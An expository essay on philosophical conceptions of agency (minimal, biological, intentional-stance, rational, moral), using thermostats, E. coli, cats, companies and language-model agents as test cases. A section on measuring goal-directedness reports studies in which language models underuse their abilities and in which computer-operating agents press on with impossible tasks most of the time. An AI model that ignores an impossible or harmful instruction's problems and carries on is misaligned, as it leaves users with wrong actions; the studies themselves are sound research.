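# Kinds of agency: moral, rational, biological, minimal and intentional-stance conceptions, and what each is useful for

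## Why philosophers distinguish several kinds of agency

In philosophy, an agent is a being that can act, and agency is both that ability and its exercise. This definition, which is close to the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, leaves open what acting requires. Some philosophers reserve the word "agent" for beings that act for reasons, or that can be held responsible for their conduct. Others apply it to bacteria, companies or software. Almost everyone agrees that a normal adult human is an agent, but philosophers disagree about which of her abilities makes her one, and therefore about what else is an agent.

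### Doing and happening

Most accounts begin from the contrast between doing something and having something happen to one. In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (2022), Ferrero gives the example of a man who is knocked over by a gust of wind, which happens to him, and then gets up, which is something he does. Ferrero also counts nosebleeds and falling asleep as things that happen to people, and building a house and playing a sonata as things they do. Doing something does not require effort, since a sailor who lets the wind carry the boat, ready to correct its course, is doing something too. Movement is not enough either, since if someone else lifts a woman's arm, she has not raised it.

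The difference between doing something and having it happen to you matters because it affects which questions make sense. When an agent does something, we can ask what it was for and whether it succeeded, whereas we can ask only what caused a nosebleed. If the agent is an adult human, we can also ask her to justify herself. Coughs, sneezes and blinks are harder to classify. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that a person has in some thin sense "done" these things, although she was usually passive throughout.

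"Act" also has a much broader sense, in which nearly everything acts. The sun acts on butter by melting it, and soap is a cleansing agent. In *Three Fallacies about Action*, Hyman defends this usage, arguing that to act is to cause a change. The agent is whatever causes the change and the patient is whatever undergoes it, so a boxer is the agent of the punch he lands and the patient of the punch he takes. Hyman also denies that people speak loosely when they say that wasps build nests. In his view, "build" means the same thing for wasps as for a man putting up a shed, though we also assume that the man knows what he is doing.

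Hyman traces the habit of treating human action as the only real kind of action to the seventeenth century, when several influential thinkers held that matter is inert. John Locke argued that a billiard ball that strikes another only passes on motion it had already received, and that we get the idea of producing motion from moving our own limbs at will. Hyman replies that motion is not a thing that can be passed from one ball to another. Besides, conservation laws apply to a moving arm as much as to a moving ball, so if Locke's argument worked, it would show that people do not act either.

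That reply and the point about verbs both seem right. But the broad usage doesn't help much with the questions raised by the contrast between doing and happening. The sun had no goal when it melted the butter, and it could not have made a mistake. The conceptions of agency that philosophers debate are attempts to say when questions about goals and mistakes do apply.

### How the single notion broke up

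In the twentieth century, largely through the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, intentional action became the model of agency. An intentional action is something a person does on purpose and, typically, for a reason. The model is attractive because a person's reasons can both explain a movement and make sense of it. For example, a man's thirst and his belief that a glass contains water explain why his arm moves towards it and also make sense of his moving it. But the word "intentional" never had a fully settled meaning. Ferrero distinguishes a weak reading from a strong one. The weak reading covers any purposive behaviour, perhaps with a mental representation of the purpose, and so includes the behaviour of many animals. The strong reading also requires understanding one's goals as goals, planning, and being ready to give reasons.

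One difficulty with the model is that it rules out agency in creatures that lack beliefs, desires and intentions. Davidson thought that only a being with language could have such states. If he is right, the model implies that a cat stalking a bird is not acting. But Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1978 that a spider crossing a table controls the movements of its own legs, and that those movements have a purpose for the spider. Some philosophers attribute agency even to bacteria, though few would say that bacteria have beliefs.

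Some human actions raise the same problem on a smaller scale. People drive a familiar route, or answer one another in a jazz improvisation, without planning each movement, and some philosophers think that such skills need no inner representations at all. Defenders of the model answer that the skilled movements serve longer-term intentions, such as the driver's intention to get home. That answer seems fair for drivers, but it doesn't help with bacteria. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, concludes more generally that taking intentional action as the starting point makes it hard to say anything positive about what more elementary agency is.

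Frankfurt also helped raise the other difficulty, which concerns persons. In a 1971 paper, he observed that people care which of their desires move them. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish that she didn't. If she lights one, she acts intentionally and on her own desire, but she does not endorse that desire. Frankfurt held that this capacity to evaluate one's own motives distinguishes persons from other agents. An account that mentions only a desire, a belief and a resulting movement leaves this capacity out.

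Philosophers can keep the model as an account of one central kind of agency and allow for both simpler and more refined kinds. This is more modest than discarding the model, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it with some sympathy. Ferrero's *Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency* (2022) reflects this practice, with separate chapters on minimal, animal, intentional and rational agency. The division makes sense because, as Ferrero notes, it is hard to explain acting for reasons with an account that begins with organisms keeping themselves alive, and hard to explain simple life with one that begins with reasons.

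### The basic terms

An intentional state is one that is about something. For example, the belief that the shop is shut is about the shop. On most views, a headache is not an intentional state, because it isn't about anything. The term is easily confused with "intentional" in the sense of "on purpose", but intentions are only one kind of intentional state, along with beliefs, hopes and fears.

A representation is something in a system that stands for how things are, or for how they are to be. Representations of how things are can be wrong, as when a man misremembers where he left his keys and looks in the wrong drawer. Philosophers usually take beliefs and desires to be representations, which is why it matters so much when we ascribe them. Kim Sterelny has argued that we can sometimes replace an explanation in terms of desires with an equally good one in terms of drives, which are more basic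 mechanisms that need not represent anything.

A goal is an outcome towards which a system directs its behaviour. Someone looking for her keys tries a second pocket when the first is empty, and stops looking once she has them. Such persistence is the usual sign of a goal, but an imperfect one, since a marble released anywhere in a bowl also ends up at the bottom, and few people would say it was trying to get there. Goals also differ in where they come from. A goal is intrinsic when a system has it through its own organisation, as when an animal seeks food, and derived when the system has it only because a designer or user set it, as when someone sets an alarm clock for seven.

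A norm is a standard by which something can go well or badly for a system, or by which someone can act rightly or wrongly. Britain's rule of driving on the left is a norm. The range of body temperature outside which a person falls ill is also a norm, though in a different way. Norms, unlike laws of nature, allow for failure. A driver can stray to the right, but a planet cannot fail to obey gravity, as Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde remark in *Defining Agency* (2009). Barandiaran later connected norms with goals in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025): where there are agents, norms take the place of laws and goals take the place of equilibria. On this view, the marble has an equilibrium but no goal.

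Responsibility here means answerability. Ferrero compares a dog that chases someone with a human who does the same. The dog may have its reasons, but it does not grasp them as reasons, and nobody can sensibly demand that it justify itself. The human owes an explanation and, without a good one, ought to stop or take the blame, unless an excuse or exemption applies.

A moral agent is a being that can do right or wrong and be held responsible for it. A moral patient is a being that can be wronged. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent, while the nurse looking after it is both. Hyman uses "patient" more broadly, so that the melting butter also counts as one.

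### Five conceptions

Something has minimal agency if it adjusts its behaviour to circumstances in pursuit of a goal, whether or not it has a mind. Philosophers and scientists use the concept to ask which things pursue goals and which only move or react.

A system has biological agency when it regulates its exchanges with its surroundings to keep itself in existence. This conception addresses how a system could have goals of its own, rather than only goals that an observer attributes to it.

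Daniel Dennett asked when an observer can legitimately explain behaviour by beliefs and desires. His intentional stance is a strategy for predicting what a thing will do by ascribing to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have and assuming that it acts rationally on them. Anything whose behaviour is usefully and extensively predictable in this way is an intentional system.

A rational agent acts for reasons, and philosophers use this conception to ask what makes a bodily movement an action that can be understood and criticised as such. Decision theorists use "rational agent" differently, to mean a system whose choices fit some ranking of outcomes. "Consistent chooser" is a less misleading name for such a system, since it might choose consistently without acting for reasons.

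Moral agency is the capacity to do right or wrong and to answer for it. It concerns whom people may praise, blame and punish.

Philosophers use "minimal agency" in two ways. The agency that Barandiaran and colleagues find in very simple living systems, and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as "minimal agency", involves self-maintenance, meaning that the agent acts in ways that help to keep it going. Other philosophers require less. At a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers in May 2026, Jeff Sebo of New York University set out a scheme with three levels, which Facal (2026) summarises in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*. Its minimal level consists of goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy. The next level adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and the highest adds reflection on them. A device that pursued a goal but did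 nothing to preserve itself could pass a test of goal pursuit and would fail one of self-maintenance, so two writers could agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether it had "minimal agency". From here on, "minimal agency" means the pursuit of a goal, and "biological agency" means agency that involves self-maintenance.

### Six test cases

The conceptions are easiest to compare when one applies them to the same things. Six examples will serve throughout.

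A thermostat turns the heating on when a room falls below a set temperature and off when the room is warm enough. In older models, a strip of two metals bends as it cools and closes an electrical contact.

*Escherichia coli*, or *E. coli*, is a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, with no nervous system. It swims in fairly straight runs, broken by tumbles that turn it in a new, roughly random direction. Receptors on its surface bind certain nutrients and harmful substances, and the chemistry inside the cell responds to the difference between their present concentration and that of a few seconds before. When conditions are improving, the cell tumbles less often, so overall it drifts towards food and away from poison.

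An ordinary domestic cat stalks birds, freezes when one looks up, and comes to the kitchen at the sound of a tin, but it cannot explain why it does these things.

A four-year-old can often explain why she did something, though not always convincingly. She makes promises and breaks them. Her parents scold her for hitting her brother, but no court would try her for it.

A company has directors, employees and shareholders, and procedures that turn their votes and signatures into the company's decisions. It owns property, makes contracts and can be sued. It may keep to a policy long after everyone who adopted the policy has left.

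The last case is an agent built around a language model, a program that developers have trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and have usually trained further to follow instructions. By itself, the model only takes in text and produces more text. To make an agent of it, developers run it in a loop with tools, such as a web search, a calendar and a way of running code. An ordinary program gives the model the user's task and a description of the available tools. When the model's output contains a request for a tool in an agreed format, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again on the whole text. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the system reaches a limit on time or cost.

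Suppose a user asks a model to find the cheapest train to Lyon on Friday morning and add it to her calendar. The model first outputs a search request, and an ordinary program returns a list of trains. The model then outputs a request to add the cheapest one to the calendar, but gets back a message that she has a dentist's appointment at that time. Its third output is a request to add a later train, which succeeds. The calendar has now changed, which would not have happened if the model had only written a paragraph about trains. The model itself normally stays the same throughout. The growing text and any changes the tools have made in the world carry over from one round to the next.

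Computer scientists call such a system an agent because it carries out tasks with tools and adjusts to the results. Facal observes that they often use the term without assuming that the system has subjective experience or moral responsibility.

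## Minimal agency: pursuing a goal

Minimal agency is the least demanding of the five conceptions, but it is still hard to say what pursuing a goal is without mentioning desires or intentions. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), an influential early attempt, explained purpose in terms of feedback. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

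### Purpose as feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues treated anything, animal or machine, as an object with inputs and outputs, and ignored what it is like inside. An output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and an input is any outside event that modifies the object. They called behaviour purposeful when it aims at some final condition, and held that all such behaviour requires negative feedback. The object receives signals about how far it is from its goal and responds in ways that reduce the distance. A torpedo that steers itself towards its target is purposeful, but a clock is not, even though its maker had a purpose, because its movement doesn't aim at any final condition.

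On this account, a goal can explain behaviour without a future event causing a present one, which removes an old worry about goals. In a feedback system, the present error causes the behaviour. Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees and the room cools to 18. The cooled strip switches the heating on, and when the strip has warmed, it switches the heating off again. No step depends on a future event, since the heating would have come on even if the boiler had then broken down and the room had never reached 20 degrees.

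Feedback accounts have more trouble with goals that don't exist. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out that a cat may wait at a mousehole when there is no mouse behind it, so no signals can be coming from the mouse. We could say that the cat is responding to the hole, but then the goal no longer guides the behaviour. Or we could say that something inside the cat stands for a mouse, but that brings in representation, which the account was supposed to do without. The problem doesn't arise for thermostats because a room always has a temperature.

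### Persistence, plasticity and cheap goals

Another approach is to look for signs of goal pursuit in patterns of behaviour. Behaviour is persistent if it reaches the same end despite disturbances, and plastic if it reaches that end from many starting points and by different routes.

A thermostat is persistent within limits. If someone opens a window, the heating runs longer and the room gets back to 20 degrees, unless the weather is too cold for the boiler. Its plasticity is more limited. It can bring the room to 20 from 12 or from 17, but it has only one switch, so the routes differ only in how long the heating stays on. When the boiler fails, the thermostat keeps its contact closed, whereas a cat that finds the kitchen door shut may try the window. There is also some doubt about which end the thermostat reaches. Strictly speaking, it regulates the temperature of its own strip, which is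 normally close to that of the room. If someone holds a lit match near the strip, the heating goes off even in a freezing room.

The larger difficulty is that the marble in the bowl has both marks, since it also rolls back down when someone flicks it up the side. If having both marks is enough for having a goal, then pendulums and rivers have goals too, and the concept no longer separates agents from other things.

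Ernest Nagel replied that the relevant parts of a goal-directed system must be able to vary independently of each other. When the marble moves up the side of the bowl, its position already determines the force that will bring it back. In a heated room, the cold doesn't by itself determine whether the boiler is on. If someone cut the wire between thermostat and boiler, the room would stay cold. The room returns to 20 degrees only because an additional arrangement links its temperature to the boiler. An early survey of cybernetics, *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, makes the related point that information circulates in such circuits and energy doesn't matter. The strip's slight movement controls the boiler's heat without supplying any of it. Nagel's condition excludes the marble and keeps the thermostat, which seems about right for a conception of agency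 that requires no mind.

Tyler Burge set a higher standard in *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009), which defines primitive agency as behaviour by a whole organism that comes from its own central behavioural capacities. Digestion doesn't count, because only part of the organism does it, and neither does drifting in a current. But a paramecium, a single-celled organism that swims by beating its hairs in coordination, is a primitive agent. Primitive agency doesn't require representation. In *Origins of Objectivity*, Burge distinguishes perception, a capacity for "objectified representation", from merely registering information. *E. coli* registers the concentration of a nutrient, so on this view it could act without perceiving anything. Burge's natural norms are standards, such as success in feeding, that apply to an organism's behaviour whether or not anyone accepts them. Many philosophers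 trace such standards to self-maintenance, and so to biological agency.

Burge's account easily excludes the marble, since a marble isn't an organism. But the same restriction also excludes thermostats, companies and language model agents, whatever they do. It is also unclear what "central capacities" are in a cell with no nervous system. In *E. coli*, a protein that drifts from the receptors to the motors controls tumbling, which could be described either as the whole cell coordinating itself or as one part triggering another. The restriction may be reasonable in a theory of animals, but we need a different test for whether a machine is pursuing a goal.

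### What a system would do if its actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for agency that can be applied to anything. Under this test, an agent is a system that would change its policy (the rule that settles what it does in each situation) if its actions had different effects. In the paper's examples, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be no different if the pipe were wider.

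In the worked example, a mouse is in the middle of a row of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. A mouse that is after the cheese will therefore go right.

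A clockwork mouse that always goes right gets the cheese just as often as the real mouse, and nobody could tell the two apart by watching them in this set-up. To distinguish them, an experimenter puts the cheese on the right with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9 and repeats the trial until the real mouse has had time to learn this. The chance of getting the cheese is now 0.30 for going right and 0.70 for going left, so the real mouse switches to the left, while the clockwork mouse keeps going right. The experimenter could instead keep the probability at 0.9 and make the ice so slippery that a mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. Going left would again be the better choice, and only the real mouse would switch.

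The real mouse has to be able to find out about the change. If the experimenter secretly moves the cheese for a single trial, the real mouse will go right as well, and the trial won't help us tell whether it has a goal. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changing how things work over a series of trials from changing what happens in one of them.

They also describe how to find out which thing the mouse values for its own sake. The experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese the same wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the slipperiness of the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means of getting cheese. A similar test shows whether the mouse was responding to the effects of its choices. If it was, it should stop adjusting to the location of the cheese when its choices no longer affect where it ends up.

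The marble fails the test because it rolls down whatever slope is under it and doesn't climb out of a shallow dip to reach a deeper one. Cats, four-year-olds and companies pass, at least on many matters. *E. coli* does worse than its skill at finding food might suggest. It also swims towards chemicals that resemble a nutrient but are useless to it, and an individual cell doesn't learn to stop.

The thermostat also fails the test, because if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it will turn the cooler on whenever the room is too cold. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, since its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. They say the same of many systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward. The policy usually stays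 the same after training, so the trained system fails the test, but the training process passes.

This seems more informative about training than about thermostats. With the thermostat, the engineers do all the adapting, and they were agents already. By the same reasoning, a rock and the plumber who chose it to block a pipe would together be an agent. But a training process adapts the policy automatically, and the engineers needn't know in advance which policy will result.

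A language model agent is harder to classify. The model doesn't change after training, but the text it reads grows as it works and can include information about the effects of its actions. If the calendar tool in the Lyon example returned a message saying that the command for adding entries now deleted them, a capable model would probably look for another way to add the train. One could describe this as a change of policy or as a single fixed policy responding to a longer text, and the test gives a different result for each description.

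Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents choose optimally in every situation. Real cats don't, so such an experiment on a cat provides evidence of a goal but not proof.

### Whether having a goal depends on the observer's choices

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem of alternative descriptions is completely general. It starts from four conditions for agency, taken largely from Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. The paper argues that whether a system meets any of these conditions depends on a prior choice by the observer, and it calls a set of such choices a reference frame.

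The boundary is the easiest case. Niels Bohr noted that a stick in a person's hand may or may not count as part of the person, depending on the activity. Similarly, we could draw the boundary of a language model agent around the model alone, or include the program that runs the loop and the tools. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result of their causal test for the source of action depends on which variables the investigator includes in the causal model.

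Goals depend on the frame because any behaviour fits some goal. A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees behaves as if its goal were to set the temperature to 20, and one could credit a rock with the goal of rolling downhill. Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng made this point precisely for the problem of inferring a system's rewards from its behaviour. If every outcome has a reward of zero, all actions are equally good, so anything the system does is consistent with a reward of zero. To rule out such goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or, as Dennett proposes, for useful ones. The observer also has to decide what counts as adapting. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change in the rule does.

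Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. They propose that a system can be an agent only if its past activity changes how it transforms its inputs. Thermostats fail this condition. But applying it also seems to involve some choices about how to describe a system. They list on/off thermostats among the systems without memory, and "bang bang" thermostats, an engineer's name for the same kind of device, among those with memory.

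Abel and colleagues seem to have shown that one has to make choices before asking whether a system has a goal. They call these choices arbitrary, but it doesn't follow that the answers are arbitrary too. A passenger's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but once we choose the platform as our frame, there is a fact about how fast she is moving. The comparison isn't perfect, because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and Abel and colleagues have no such rules so far. They also say that they lack a formal definition of a frame, a proof of their claim and a settled principle for choosing between frames.

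Some differences between systems also remain in every frame we would have reason to use. If someone opens a window in January, a working thermostat responds and a stuck one doesn't. Saying that the stuck one has the goal of 20 degrees doesn't help us predict anything beyond what we can predict from knowing it is stuck. So anyone who claims that a system has a goal should state where the system's boundary is and what counts as adapting. The claim is stronger if it still holds under reasonable changes to these choices, but researchers have not yet agreed on which changes are reasonable.

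### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

A language model that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or it may not be using the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they calculate it from average results on a task:

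$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of capabilities} - \text{random result}}$$

Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm high on average, and a model that could reach 18 cm by using its abilities fully builds to 17 cm. Its score is two-thirds. A model with poor abilities can still score 1, which is full goal-directedness, by doing as well as those abilities allow.

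No one can directly observe what a model would achieve if it used its capabilities fully. Everitt and colleagues therefore broke each task into parts, tested the models on each part separately, and simulated how well they would do on the whole task if they did each part as well as they had in the separate tests.

The tasks took place in a text-based world containing three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the highest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement contained a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height. In another task, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers that were as equal as possible. In a harder version, it had to build the towers while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted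 it. In the hardest version, it also wasn't told the heights.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models often took too few measurements, and all eight took fewer per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower without doing so.

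The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which is some evidence that goal-directedness is a stable trait of a model. Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence directly, with a tower that fell once it reached a certain height, leaving the model to rebuild it or give up. The results matched the earlier order except for the Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told its answer was unimportant, but even with encouragement it did less well than its abilities allowed.

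A low score need not mean that a model has no goals, because it may be pursuing a different one. For example, developers may train models to give short answers and finish promptly, and measuring each block once serves those aims quite well. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and claim to measure only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so their method is now more interesting than the scores.

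Agents can also pursue a given goal too readily. *Just Do It!?* (2025) reports tests of computer-operating agents on tasks where they should have stopped or reconsidered. One impossible task was to set aside 20,000 gigabytes of disk space as extra memory. On average, the models showed an intention to continue anyway in 80.8% of cases. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, at 63.3%. This is compatible with Everitt and colleagues' findings, since a model might skimp on the work without ever questioning the instruction.

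*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal square on a grid written as text, moving one step at a time. It chose the best available step 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model reached the goal from different starting points and by different routes.

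In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door and left the key where it was. This resembles the test in *Discovering Agents* for telling means from ends. If the key mattered only as a way of opening the door, the model should now ignore it. It mostly did, but it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken steps went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If they are right, that association was interfering with its pursuit of the goal in the prompt.

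Arghal and colleagues also trained small networks, known as probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were blurred, but on average they placed the goal within two steps of its true position. An average of 57.9% of the steps that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from a poor map of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal, although a blurred map will also agree with some mistakes by chance. More seriously, altering the activity the probes had read didn't change the model's choices when the researchers altered one layer at a time, only when they altered all layers at once. So the model contains information about the goal, but it isn't yet clear that it uses the information the probes found to choose its steps.

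### What the conception is good for

The minimal conception of agency is mainly useful for prediction. If a system is pursuing a goal, it will probably find another way when someone blocks its route, and we couldn't predict that from a record of its past movements alone. This matters for keeping a cat off a table and for deciding which tools to give a language model agent. The conception also suggests checking for a goal by changing what the system's actions lead to and seeing whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

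Finding a goal in this way doesn't show whose goal it is, or that the system considered any alternatives. The thermostat's goal, for example, comes from whoever set the dial. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) sets thermostats aside because it focuses on deliberation, such as deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. It requires an agent to build a model of the world, use it to compare the likely results of different actions, and reliably perform the best one.

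The gap between the two conceptions may be smaller for more capable systems. Adlam and colleagues cite a proof by Jonathan Richens and others that any system able to complete long, goal-directed tasks in complex environments must in effect have an accurate predictive model of its environment. If so, only fairly simple systems can pursue goals without representing anything. But a system can have such a model without acting for reasons in the demanding sense. A cat, for example, may anticipate where a bird will land without being able to ask itself whether it should chase the bird.

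## Biological agency: acting to keep oneself in existence

A thermostat aims at 20 degrees because someone set it to 20, and it loses nothing if the room stays cold. A hungry bacterium seems different, because nobody gave it the goal of finding food and it will die if it finds none. Defenders of the biological conception draw on this contrast to argue that a system has goals of its own, or intrinsic goals, only if its existence depends on what it does.

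### From self-production to agency

The claim grew out of work by two Chilean biologists, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. In the early 1970s they introduced the word "autopoiesis", or self-production, for what they took to be the defining feature of living things. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own boundary and the components that carry out the processes. In a cell, enzymes build molecules, some of which become new enzymes while others join the membrane that keeps the enzymes together. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it produces cars rather than the parts of the factory itself.

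Maturana and Varela described living systems as purposeless machines and thought that purposes belonged only to an observer's description. Varela later changed his mind. In *Life after Kant* (2002), he and Andreas Weber argued that an organism has a purpose of its own, which is to go on existing. They drew on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who had stressed that an organism persists only by constantly renewing itself, whereas a lump of matter persists by inertia. Barandiaran and colleagues quote Jonas's remark about metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal".

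Ezequiel Di Paolo, one of those colleagues, had noticed a gap in this reasoning in 2005. Autopoiesis has no degrees, since a cell either produces itself or doesn't. Until it dies, a cell drifting towards poison produces itself just as fully as one drifting away, so the definition gives no sense in which things are going badly for it. Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, the capacity to respond to a dangerous limit before reaching it. A cell with adaptivity can act to help itself survive, so it begins to make sense to call it an agent.

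### Individuality, asymmetry and normativity

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran and colleagues compared definitions of "agent" from robotics, AI and biology and found that they share the idea of a system doing something by itself, according to a goal or norm, within an environment. They drew three conditions from this idea, and they consider each necessary for agency and all three together sufficient.

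The individuality condition requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings through its own activity. An observer can group a table, a lamp and a computer into a "workplace", but only the observer's interests unite them. If every agent depended on an observer for its unity, each observer, being an agent too, would need another observer, and so on without end. A gas in a bottle fails the condition because the bottle holds it together. A cell meets it by making its own membrane, which it does whatever frame of reference an observer chooses. The condition therefore partly answers the worry that an agent's boundary depends on the observer. However, the regress argument shows only that some agents must unify themselves, which is less than Barandiaran and colleagues want, because other agents could still owe their unity to those.

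Interactional asymmetry is the requirement that the system be the source of what it does. This is harder to pin down than it sounds. One might say that the source is whatever supplies the energy, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. One might look instead for statistical signs that changes in the system precede changes in its surroundings. But a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move in almost the same way, apart from a split second at the top. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on the idea that an agent modulates its interaction with the environment, which they express in three equations:

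$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E) \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E) \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$$

Here *S* is the state of the agent, *E* is the state of the environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The equations for *S* and *E* are symmetrical because each influences the other. The asymmetry comes from the last equation, in which the agent's own state changes one of the conditions, *p*, during some interval *T*. The diver's leg muscles replace standing on rock with falling through air, and gravity then causes nearly all of the motion, whereas the person who slips makes no such change. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller can often choose what to treat as a condition and what to treat as an ordinary variable, so this part of their account still depends on the observer's choices.

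The normativity condition requires the system to act according to a norm of its own. A woman with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of her tremors, but the tremors are not actions, because no goal of hers makes one tremor a success and another a failure. A standard held by someone else is not enough, because then any machine that failed to do what its owner wanted would qualify. In an organism, self-maintenance supplies the standard, since some temperatures and chemicals allow it to continue and others don't, regardless of any observer.

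A system can meet both this condition and the individuality condition without acting. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth keeps the kitten's temperature within the range it needs to live, but the mother is the one acting. Similarly, a cell may benefit from water or sugar that seeps through its membrane, even though the cell did nothing to bring it in.

Barandiaran and colleagues then describe a kind of organisation that would satisfy all three conditions. Their definition, which doesn't mention cells or chemistry, starts with a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, so any of them would run down in isolation. Such a network is an agent when it changes its exchanges with the environment in ways that help maintain some of its processes.

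### How *E. coli* meets the conditions

*E. coli* swims by rotating long filaments, each driven by a motor at its base. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a run of about a second. When one or more motors turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second.

An enzyme attached to the receptors activates a messenger protein, which makes the motors more likely to turn clockwise and the cell more likely to tumble. When a nutrient binds to the receptors, the enzyme slows down and the cell tumbles less. Meanwhile, other enzymes gradually modify the receptors until tumbling returns to its usual rate. This correction lags behind the concentration outside, which gives the cell the short memory it needs to compare present with past. The cell has no information about where it is. Barandiaran and colleagues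 note that from the cell's point of view there are only rising and falling intensities, and that the gradient on the microscope slide exists as a spatial pattern only for the observer.

The cell counts as an individual because its metabolism makes its membrane, receptors and motors. It modulates its interaction with the environment by changing how often it tumbles, which changes the chemical concentrations it meets. Its swimming matters to its survival because it brings the cell to more food, which the cell needs to keep its proton pumps running and to make new proteins. The pumps use energy from food to push protons out through the membrane, and the protons turn the motors as they flow back in.

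In the 1960s, Julius Adler found that mutant *E. coli* that cannot metabolise the sugar galactose still swim towards it. This swimming therefore depends on whether a molecule fits a receptor, not on whether it benefits the cell. That is a problem for Barandiaran and colleagues, who hold that an agent must regulate itself as a whole, because a part that follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest acts on the system like an outside constraint. Their example of an agent is a bacterium whose movement depends on its metabolism, and they list reflex-like mechanisms among the questions they have not settled. *E. coli* does have another receptor that responds to changes in the cell's energy production. It is therefore an awkward standard example, because on a strict reading some of its swimming is agency and some may not be.

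### A candle flame and a robot vacuum cleaner

A candle flame also keeps itself going. Its heat melts the wax, draws it up the wick and vaporises it, and the rising hot air pulls in fresh oxygen. The philosopher Mark Bickhard uses the flame as an example of the simplest kind of self-maintenance. But the flame cannot switch to another way of burning when the wax runs low, whereas a bacterium in worsening conditions can tumble and set off in a new direction. Barandiaran makes the same point about tornadoes, which vanish when the weather changes. He adds that in the simplest self-organising systems no part has its own function. In the rolling currents that form in a pan of heated liquid, for example, every molecule contributes in the same way.

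Unlike the flame, a robot vacuum cleaner acts to renew its energy supply, driving to its charging dock when its battery runs low. But if it never gets there, it stops running with its wheels and program intact, and someone can charge it next year. Recharging also doesn't replace its worn brushes. Barandiaran classes robots with rocks and crystals as conservative structures, which hold together without a continuous flow of energy, and he points out that robots need people to design and maintain them. The robot's goal of recharging is derived, since it serves the owner's wish for clean floors.

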